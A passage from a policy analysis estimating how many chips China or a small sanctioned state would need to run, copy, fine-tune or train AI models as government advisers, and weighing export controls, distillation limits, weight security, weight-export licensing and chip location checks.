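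The supply of published models isn't guaranteed either. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models private, and the House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. China's own leaders could use these models without a public release, but a small sanctioned state might have to keep an old model longer than it planned.

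Newer top models also tend to need more memory. Kimi K3, released three months after V4-Pro, is almost twice its size. Scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. At V4-Pro's average of about 0.6 bytes per parameter, a model that size would take up 6 terabytes. Holding it would require at least six H20 servers, or 48 chips, and conversations would need more room. A state would have to keep adding servers to always run the best model, but could keep removing them if it only needed a fixed level of ability.

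### Copying through distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers, then use the grades in reinforcement learning. Neither method requires the stronger model's weights, so anyone who can open an account on a public service can try.

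Companies have done this on a large scale. According to Creative Collaboration's *The US just told China to stop copying its AI* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to make up for a shortage of chips.

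The training takes few chips. If those 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 32 billion tokens. Training all of V4-Pro's weights on them would take 184 H20s about 12 days and require about 0.1% of the arithmetic used in the model's initial training. The provider's chips generate the answers, so collecting them takes none of the copier's own chips.

That calculation assumes the copier already has a strong model. Distillation improves an existing model but can't give a weak one everything the stronger model knows, and Anthropic notes that copiers need a minimum amount of computing power to distill well. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped. Scaling01 noticed that Chinese models began improving faster than American ones on one index in the autumn of 2025, but lists several explanations besides distillation, including that catching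 up is easier than leading.

To copy another model's strategic judgement, a government would also have to send a foreign company thousands of questions about strategy, and the pattern of those questions could reveal the government's concerns. Asking about invented countries and old crises would hide some of this, but the answers might be less useful for training.

American measures against distillation have come mostly from the companies. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require a public list of the foreign entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). A day later, the White House issued a memorandum, which The Next Web (2026) describes as a policy statement that told agencies to share intelligence with developers but announced no sanctions. By mid-October, the government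 had not put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist for distillation, Zhou reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

Anthropic introduced technical limits that month. Zhou explains that users can no longer alter the record of a conversation, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning. That reasoning is valuable to a copier because it shows how the model reached its answer. By late November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their rules on using their models' output to train other models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026).

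### Training a successor

A state that can't obtain or copy a better model has to train one, which requires chips in bulk. DeepSeek-V4 illustrates the difference between training a model and running it. CFR, an American think tank, notes that DeepSeek optimised the model to run on Huawei's chips, while US officials say the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips.

Repeating V4-Pro's initial training would take about 12,000 H20s for three months, less than 1% of the number China bought legally. But the resulting model would be one that was already eight months behind in April 2026. Competing with the current leaders costs far more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 to $3 per chip per hour, $10 billion would rent between 1.5 and 2.3 million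 chips for the quarter, which is about the number of H100-equivalents in all of China at the end of 2025. Much of that money goes to serving customers, which a state adviser doesn't need to do, but a large share also goes to training and experiments.

An Alibaba executive quoted by Egypt Independent described the same difficulty, saying that American companies were putting "massive compute" into research on their next models while Chinese ones were stretched thin. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap could last "for quite some time", partly because of the cost of large training clusters.

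The November rule on rented chips may already be delaying successor models. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may not appear until 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes such delays to both the chip rules and the limits on distillation, so it is hard to say how much delay the chip rules alone would cause.

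A longer interval between releases leaves an adviser further behind on average:

average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases

If each new model is six months behind at release, a government that always uses the latest one is nine months behind on average when releases come every six months, and a year behind when they come every twelve. The longest lag, just before a new release, rises from 12 months to 18. A chip shortage could also put each new model further behind at release. Anthropic argues that stricter controls and less distillation could together produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, though it competes with the companies those measures would hold back.

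The lead could grow faster as AI systems do more of the research. Developers find better training methods by running experiments, and more chips allow more experiments. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound, because models will increasingly design the experiments and help build their own successors. A rival with stolen weights would have an equally good AI researcher, but to run thousands of copies and carry out the experiments they proposed, it would need far more than the eight servers that are enough to advise twenty leaders.

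But more copies may not speed up progress proportionally. A July report listed by Epoch AI argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results could limit the pace. A follower can also run fewer experiments by copying methods that the leader has published or that former employees describe. Computing power would still matter more for the successor than for the adviser, but a tenfold advantage in chips might produce much less than a tenfold advantage in research.

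## Judging what chip controls would delay, and which other measures apply

Whether chip controls stop a use of an acquired model depends mainly on how many chips the use needs. The table below gives the estimates for each use and a judgment of how controls would affect two rivals, China and a small sanctioned state with no chip industry. The small state can get eight servers (64 chips), about as many chips as one Shenzhen merchant allegedly handled. "Slowed" means the state has to wait longer, do less or take chips from other important work. Unless otherwise noted, the counts assume H20s and a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

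| Use | Chips | China | Small sanctioned state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering twenty leaders' questions (workload A) | 8 to 64 | Unaffected | Unaffected, apart from the price |
| The same with one of today's top models | Up to 2,000 | Unaffected | Slowed or stopped |
| Running 1,000 staff agents (workload B) | 40 to 280 | Unaffected | Slowed |
| Low-rank fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 32 for 1.5 days | Unaffected | Unaffected |
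| Fine-tuning all the weights on a billion tokens | 184 for 9 hours | Unaffected | Slowed |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1's | 512 for 18 days | Unaffected | Slowed to about five months |
| 10,000 simulated crises | 2,000 for a day | Unaffected | Slowed to about seven weeks |
| The same with a top model | 22,000 to 116,000 for a day | Slowed | Stopped |
| Reading a trillion tokens a day, unfiltered (workload C) | 11,000 to 26,000 | Slowed slightly | Stopped |
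| Training a model like V4-Pro | 12,000 for three months | Slowed slightly | Stopped |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok's | 260,000 for three months | Slowed | Stopped |
| Serving 800 million users a month | 100,000 H200s | Slowed | Stopped |
| Competing with today's leading developers | Probably several hundred thousand faster chips | Slowed | Stopped |

For China, the controls start to matter when a use needs around 10,000 chips. Even then they don't deny the government those chips, because it can take them from Chinese companies and delay the companies' work instead. The uses that China would find hardest to supply with chips are also the least like advising a few leaders.

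### A small state with eight servers

A small state could use its eight servers outside the leaders' busiest hour to run a hundred simulated crises in about half a day, or a thousand in about five days. It could also fine-tune the model on its own doctrine over a weekend. The servers would cost about $7 million at smuggled prices, which even a poor government can afford for something its leaders want badly.

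A small country is closer to being able to read intercepted messages in bulk than the table suggests, because it has less to read. The trillion tokens a day would cover 100 million people. For a country of 25 million, a system that used a very small model as a filter would need about 80 chips instead of 330.

The state could not train its own next model, though, because repeating V4-Pro's initial training on 64 H20s would take about 47 years. The state would have to download or steal each new model, and the largest ones might not fit on its servers. The weights of a model with 10 trillion parameters would fill the memory of at least six of its eight servers, and conversations would need additional memory.

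The state would also be vulnerable to chip failures. If one chip in twenty failed each year, it would lose about three annually. V4-Pro needs nearly all the memory in a server of eight 141 GB chips, so one failed chip can put a whole server out of use until someone moves a working chip from another machine. Such losses would barely affect a company with thousands of servers, but after a few years this state might have only six working servers. Controls that only made replacements slow and expensive would therefore hurt it more than they would hurt China.

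In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explicitly aim to keep AI chips away from such states. They compare chips to uranium and argue that all nations have an interest in denying chips to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and "small pariah states". Their plan involves monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location checks into the chips.

The inventory would have to be almost complete to deny a state an advisory system. If it accounted for 99.9% of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, it would still lose track of 3,400, enough for more than fifty advisory systems, each with 64 chips in eight servers. That would be an excellent result against a state trying to build a large data centre, but not against one that needs only a single advisory system.

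The small state might not need to smuggle anything, because China could give it a few Huawei servers and Chinese companies already publish models that anyone can download. China could also refuse to provide either. The small state's adviser may therefore depend more on China's decisions than on American export rules.

### Arguments about the adviser and arguments about the country

Lennart Heim has made two statements that seem to conflict. In the interview with ChinaTalk, recorded at the end of 2024, Heim said that someone who gets hold of a model's file can "reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs entirely". Heim also agreed that longer reasoning makes controls on those GPUs more important. The two fit together once the total is split into its parts:

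computing power = training + (users × requests per user × computing per answer)

Theft removes the first term, and longer reasoning raises the last factor in the second term. If answers became ten times as long, a company with a fixed number of chips could serve only about a tenth as many people. Workload A would need about 23 servers in its busiest hour instead of eight, but a state that can get eight servers can often get 23.

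Heim also argued that any particular ability gets cheaper over time, so a policy of denying one ability will eventually fail. On this view, controls work mainly by limiting how much computing power a country has, and therefore how many experiments its companies can run, how many people they can serve and how much they earn to pay for the next model.

Anthropic argues for strict controls on much the same grounds. It fears that powerful AI will remove an authoritarian government's need for human enforcers, and that China could overtake the United States in adopting AI across its economy. Both outcomes involve running very large numbers of copies of an AI. Anthropic cites a study which found that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It also cites a projection that Huawei's output will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in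 2027. Even at that level of output, Huawei could still make enough chips to run the adviser.

One part of Anthropic's argument does apply to small systems. Anthropic says that when a new model can find software vulnerabilities or direct a swarm of drones, the government that controls it can use that ability within weeks. A few copies might be enough to do serious damage. Once a rival has such a model, chip controls come too late to prevent this. They help only if they keep the rival from training the model, and they don't prevent theft.

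IFP also started from a very large number, objecting in 2025 to Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s worth $16 billion. Its proposed remedy is more relevant to the adviser because it would have based the controls partly on memory. One version would restrict any data-centre chip that comes with high-bandwidth memory of a kind already controlled when sold separately. Another would add a limit on memory bandwidth to the limits on arithmetic. Either could have covered the H20. But 64 chips are about 0.005% of those orders, so the rule would have had to stop almost every chip from reaching China to deny it an adviser.

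Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that hardware controls can do even the larger job. It gives three reasons: smugglers get around the controls, developers learn to do more with less computing power, and countries gain as much from spreading AI through society as from having the best model. The first two reasons apply even more strongly to a small adviser, which needs few chips, and fewer each year for answers of the same quality.

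Chatham House's conclusion that controls alone will largely fail is less secure when applied to China's whole AI industry. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a competitive model despite the controls. But US officials say DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned Nvidia chips. If so, the example is better evidence of weak enforcement than of chips becoming unimportant. Moonshot has also warned that its releases may come half as often without rented chips abroad, which suggests that the number of chips still matters.

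Chatham House recommends several layers of control, including limits on who may send queries to a model, what they may ask and how much they may use it. A provider can enforce these limits on a model it runs for customers, but they have no effect on a government that has the model's weights on its own servers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepts some limits on sales but opposes a complete ban. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he told Congress that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, while selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, so Nvidia has a strong financial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

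Huang's claim about dependence is the weaker half of his argument. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports only if the buyers also purchase Chinese chips. They conclude that H200 sales fill a short-term gap without changing China's drive for self-reliance. Beijing appears to want its own chip industry whether or not the United States sells to it, though a complete ban could speed up that industry's development.

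This dispute doesn't matter for China's leaders, because Huawei already makes enough chips to run their adviser. It may matter to the small sanctioned state, which could buy Chinese chips if China had any to spare. Huang's reasoning implies that a ban would eventually create a bigger Chinese exporter. Anthropic expects Chinese exports to grow without a ban, because American chips would meet demand inside China and free Huawei's for sale abroad. A few servers could leave China in either case.

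### What a twelvefold gap would change

In December 2026, *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimated how far two American policies could change the balance of computing power between the United States and China. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies could rent computing power from large US cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the United States would cut off China's access to rented and smuggled chips and withdraw the licences for H200s. The table gives American computing power as a multiple of China's.

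| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027, from 6 to 12. If America's total stayed the same, China would have half as much as it otherwise would. For example, it would have the equivalent of 1 million H100s instead of 2 million, which is about what it had at the end of 2025.

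A loss on that scale would affect almost everything that depends on volume. A Chinese company could run half as many experiments or serve half as many customers. If its next model needed 600,000 chips, it might have to wait for other companies to finish with theirs. But Workload A's 64 H20s, which equal about ten H100s in arithmetic speed, would make up 0.001% of the total instead of 0.0005%. China would have too few chips for Workload A only if the gap were more than a million to one.

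The gap matters somewhat more for large-scale search. If each government gave its adviser the same share of its country's chips, the American adviser could compare twelve times as many plans. With a weak verifier, whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the plans' actual quality, going from 1,000 plans to 12,000 would improve the chosen plan by about a fifth of a standard deviation. China could remove that advantage by giving its adviser a share twelve times as large, which it could do easily for a small system but not for its whole AI industry.

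Over time, the gap would probably affect the adviser mainly by limiting which models it could use. If the gap slowed Chinese developers, China's leaders would be using older models than American leaders unless China could steal newer ones.

If Huang is right that strict controls would make China's chip output grow quickly, and it would otherwise grow slowly, then the 2030 gap in Rhodium Group's figures would be 5 under either policy. The controls would not have widened the gap by that date. If China's output doesn't depend on American policy, strict controls would widen the gap from 5 to 17 if output grows slowly, and from 3 to 5 if it grows quickly.

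The United States would still have a larger lead in 2027, but how much that lead matters depends on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls expect it to arrive within months and think a lead during that period could be decisive. Huang describes it as one more step in ordinary development. If he is right, the US position in 2030 would matter more. Rhodium Group considers this the fundamental disagreement, and nobody has the evidence to settle it.

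Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely. Congress seems to be moving towards the strict one. Politico reported on December 3 that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a set of bills to restrict chip sales further (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Committee members want to add them to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes.

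### Keeping the weights secret

The whole problem assumes that the rival already has the model's weights, and better security could prevent that. A developer can keep the weights on a few isolated machines, limit how many employees have access, and require two of those employees to approve any copy. RAND's report on securing weights defines five levels of security. The lowest stops amateurs, the third stops criminal gangs and many insiders, and the fifth is supposed to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

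These levels distinguish between the two rivals better than chip controls do. A small state with a modest intelligence service might fail to get past the third or fourth level. China would make a leading model one of its top targets, so only the fifth level would be reassuring.

One useful safeguard is a cap on how much data can leave the machines, because a model's answers are small compared with its weights. An H20 server running V4-Pro for many users writes about 4,700 tokens a second, or roughly 1.6 gigabytes of text a day. If the network let through no more than that, a thief would need almost 600 days to copy the 960-gigabyte weights file from one server. But a thief who controlled a hundred servers could copy a different part from each and finish in six days. A cap also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

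Developers already use many of these methods, but Heim told ChinaTalk at the end of 2024 that the leading developers still had mostly ordinary corporate environments. Heim thought that they would eventually need government help to keep out foreign states, and that some cheap measures would not slow research at all. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, thought strict secrecy would make it harder to recruit foreign researchers and share ideas inside a company, and doubted that any organisation could keep all its secrets from China indefinitely.

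The main weakness of protecting model weights is that a single theft is permanent, because nobody can take back a copied file. Protection also doesn't cover published models, so even if every American company kept its weights perfectly safe, a rival could download an open model a few months behind the best. Perfect security would therefore delay the rival by only those few months, which matter far more in cyber conflict than in drafting and reading.

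### Licensing the export of weights

The United States briefly had a rule on model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the rule covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if their training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

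A company that wanted to run such a model in a foreign data centre would have had to apply before sending the weights there. The rule also came with guidance warning American cloud companies to watch for diversion when they trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handed over the weights.

The government never put the control into practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal removed the legal category for model weights. The legal drafting is fairly mature, so a future administration could bring back much the same text, but nobody has experience enforcing it.

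The licensing rule would not have stopped theft directly, because thieves would not have applied for a licence. It could have made theft harder by keeping valuable files out of foreign data centres with poor security, and it would have given prosecutors another charge to bring against an employee or middleman who helped. The rule would not have covered V4-Pro, because it did not apply to published weights and because V4-Pro's initial training took only about a tenth of the threshold. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to reach the same ability with less training.

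### Tying weights to authorised chips

A developer could instead make a stolen copy useless by encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. The manufacturer would build a secret key into each chip. Before running the model, the chip would send the developer's server a signed message identifying itself and its software (*remote attestation*). If the server recognised the chip, it would send back the key to the weights in a form that only this chip could read. The chip would then decrypt the weights inside protected memory, where even the machine's owner could not copy them.

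Such a scheme would suit a developer that wanted to install its model in an allied government's data centre. The ally could use the model but not pass it on, and a spy who copied the encrypted file would gain nothing.

Some AI chips can already keep data encrypted outside the processor and prove what software they are running. Companies developed these features mainly to protect a customer's data from other customers or from the data centre's owner. A state that had the chip in its own laboratory would be much harder to defend against, because it could spend months opening the chip, measuring its power use and interfering with its connections, and it would need to succeed only once.

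The unencrypted weights are the more serious weakness. Researchers need to change and examine a model during development, so an unencrypted copy will probably exist somewhere in the company. If a spy steals that copy, encrypting the others won't stop the rival from running the model on Huawei chips or old H20s. The United States could try to make new American chips run only models with a valid signature, but it could not make Huawei do the same, and the chips already in China would still run any model.

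### Checking where chips are

Location checks would deal with smuggling one chip at a time, which makes them the chip measure best suited to small systems. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

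Suppose an exporter is licensed to sell chips to a data centre in Singapore. A chip there could answer a nearby server in a few milliseconds. If someone had moved it to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. IFP describes this timing check as hard to fool and says it needs no new hardware.

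Tang and Tran report that early versions of location checks can place a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell Singapore from Beijing, but it can leave doubt about which country a chip is in when it is near a border. They see the checks mainly as a way to decide which chips investigators should look for first. Nvidia has written software of this kind, but as of February 2026 it seemed to work only on the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, and not on the older H20, H100 and H200, which are all good enough for an adviser.

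The industry has given different accounts of whether a legal requirement to track chips would be practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account of technical discussions in which Nvidia's staff said, though not in writing, that they could of course track the chips.

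Nvidia's public position has also changed. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, quote Huang telling senators on December 3 that computers with Nvidia chips were, regretfully, being smuggled. In his written testimony for the same hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

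The Chip Security Act, one of the bills that may go into the defence bill, would not necessarily require location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a security mechanism and could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. Rehman objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The objection is especially strong for small systems, since a buyer could borrow eight servers for the day of the visit much more easily than a thousand.

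If a state kept its AI adviser off the internet, the adviser's chips would never respond to a location check. That would be suspicious, but chips that are being repaired, stored or scrapped don't respond either. If one chip in a thousand were offline for these reasons, a fleet of 3.4 million would include 3,400 such chips. The adviser's 64 would be hard to find among them if they came from many buyers. If they all came from one data centre, investigators would have a good reason to visit it, and might catch the smuggler before the next delivery.

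The missing servers would keep working in the meantime. Nvidia says its software can't switch a chip off remotely. A chip that stopped working unless it regularly received new permission would be a much stronger control, because it would disable even an isolated adviser. It would also let the United States shut down any foreign data centre that used American chips, and allied governments might buy from someone else to avoid that risk. A software fault or a hacker could also shut the chips down.

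None of this would affect the chips China already has or those Huawei makes. New checks could still matter to the small sanctioned state within a few years, when its servers begin to fail and every replacement chip on the market reports its location.
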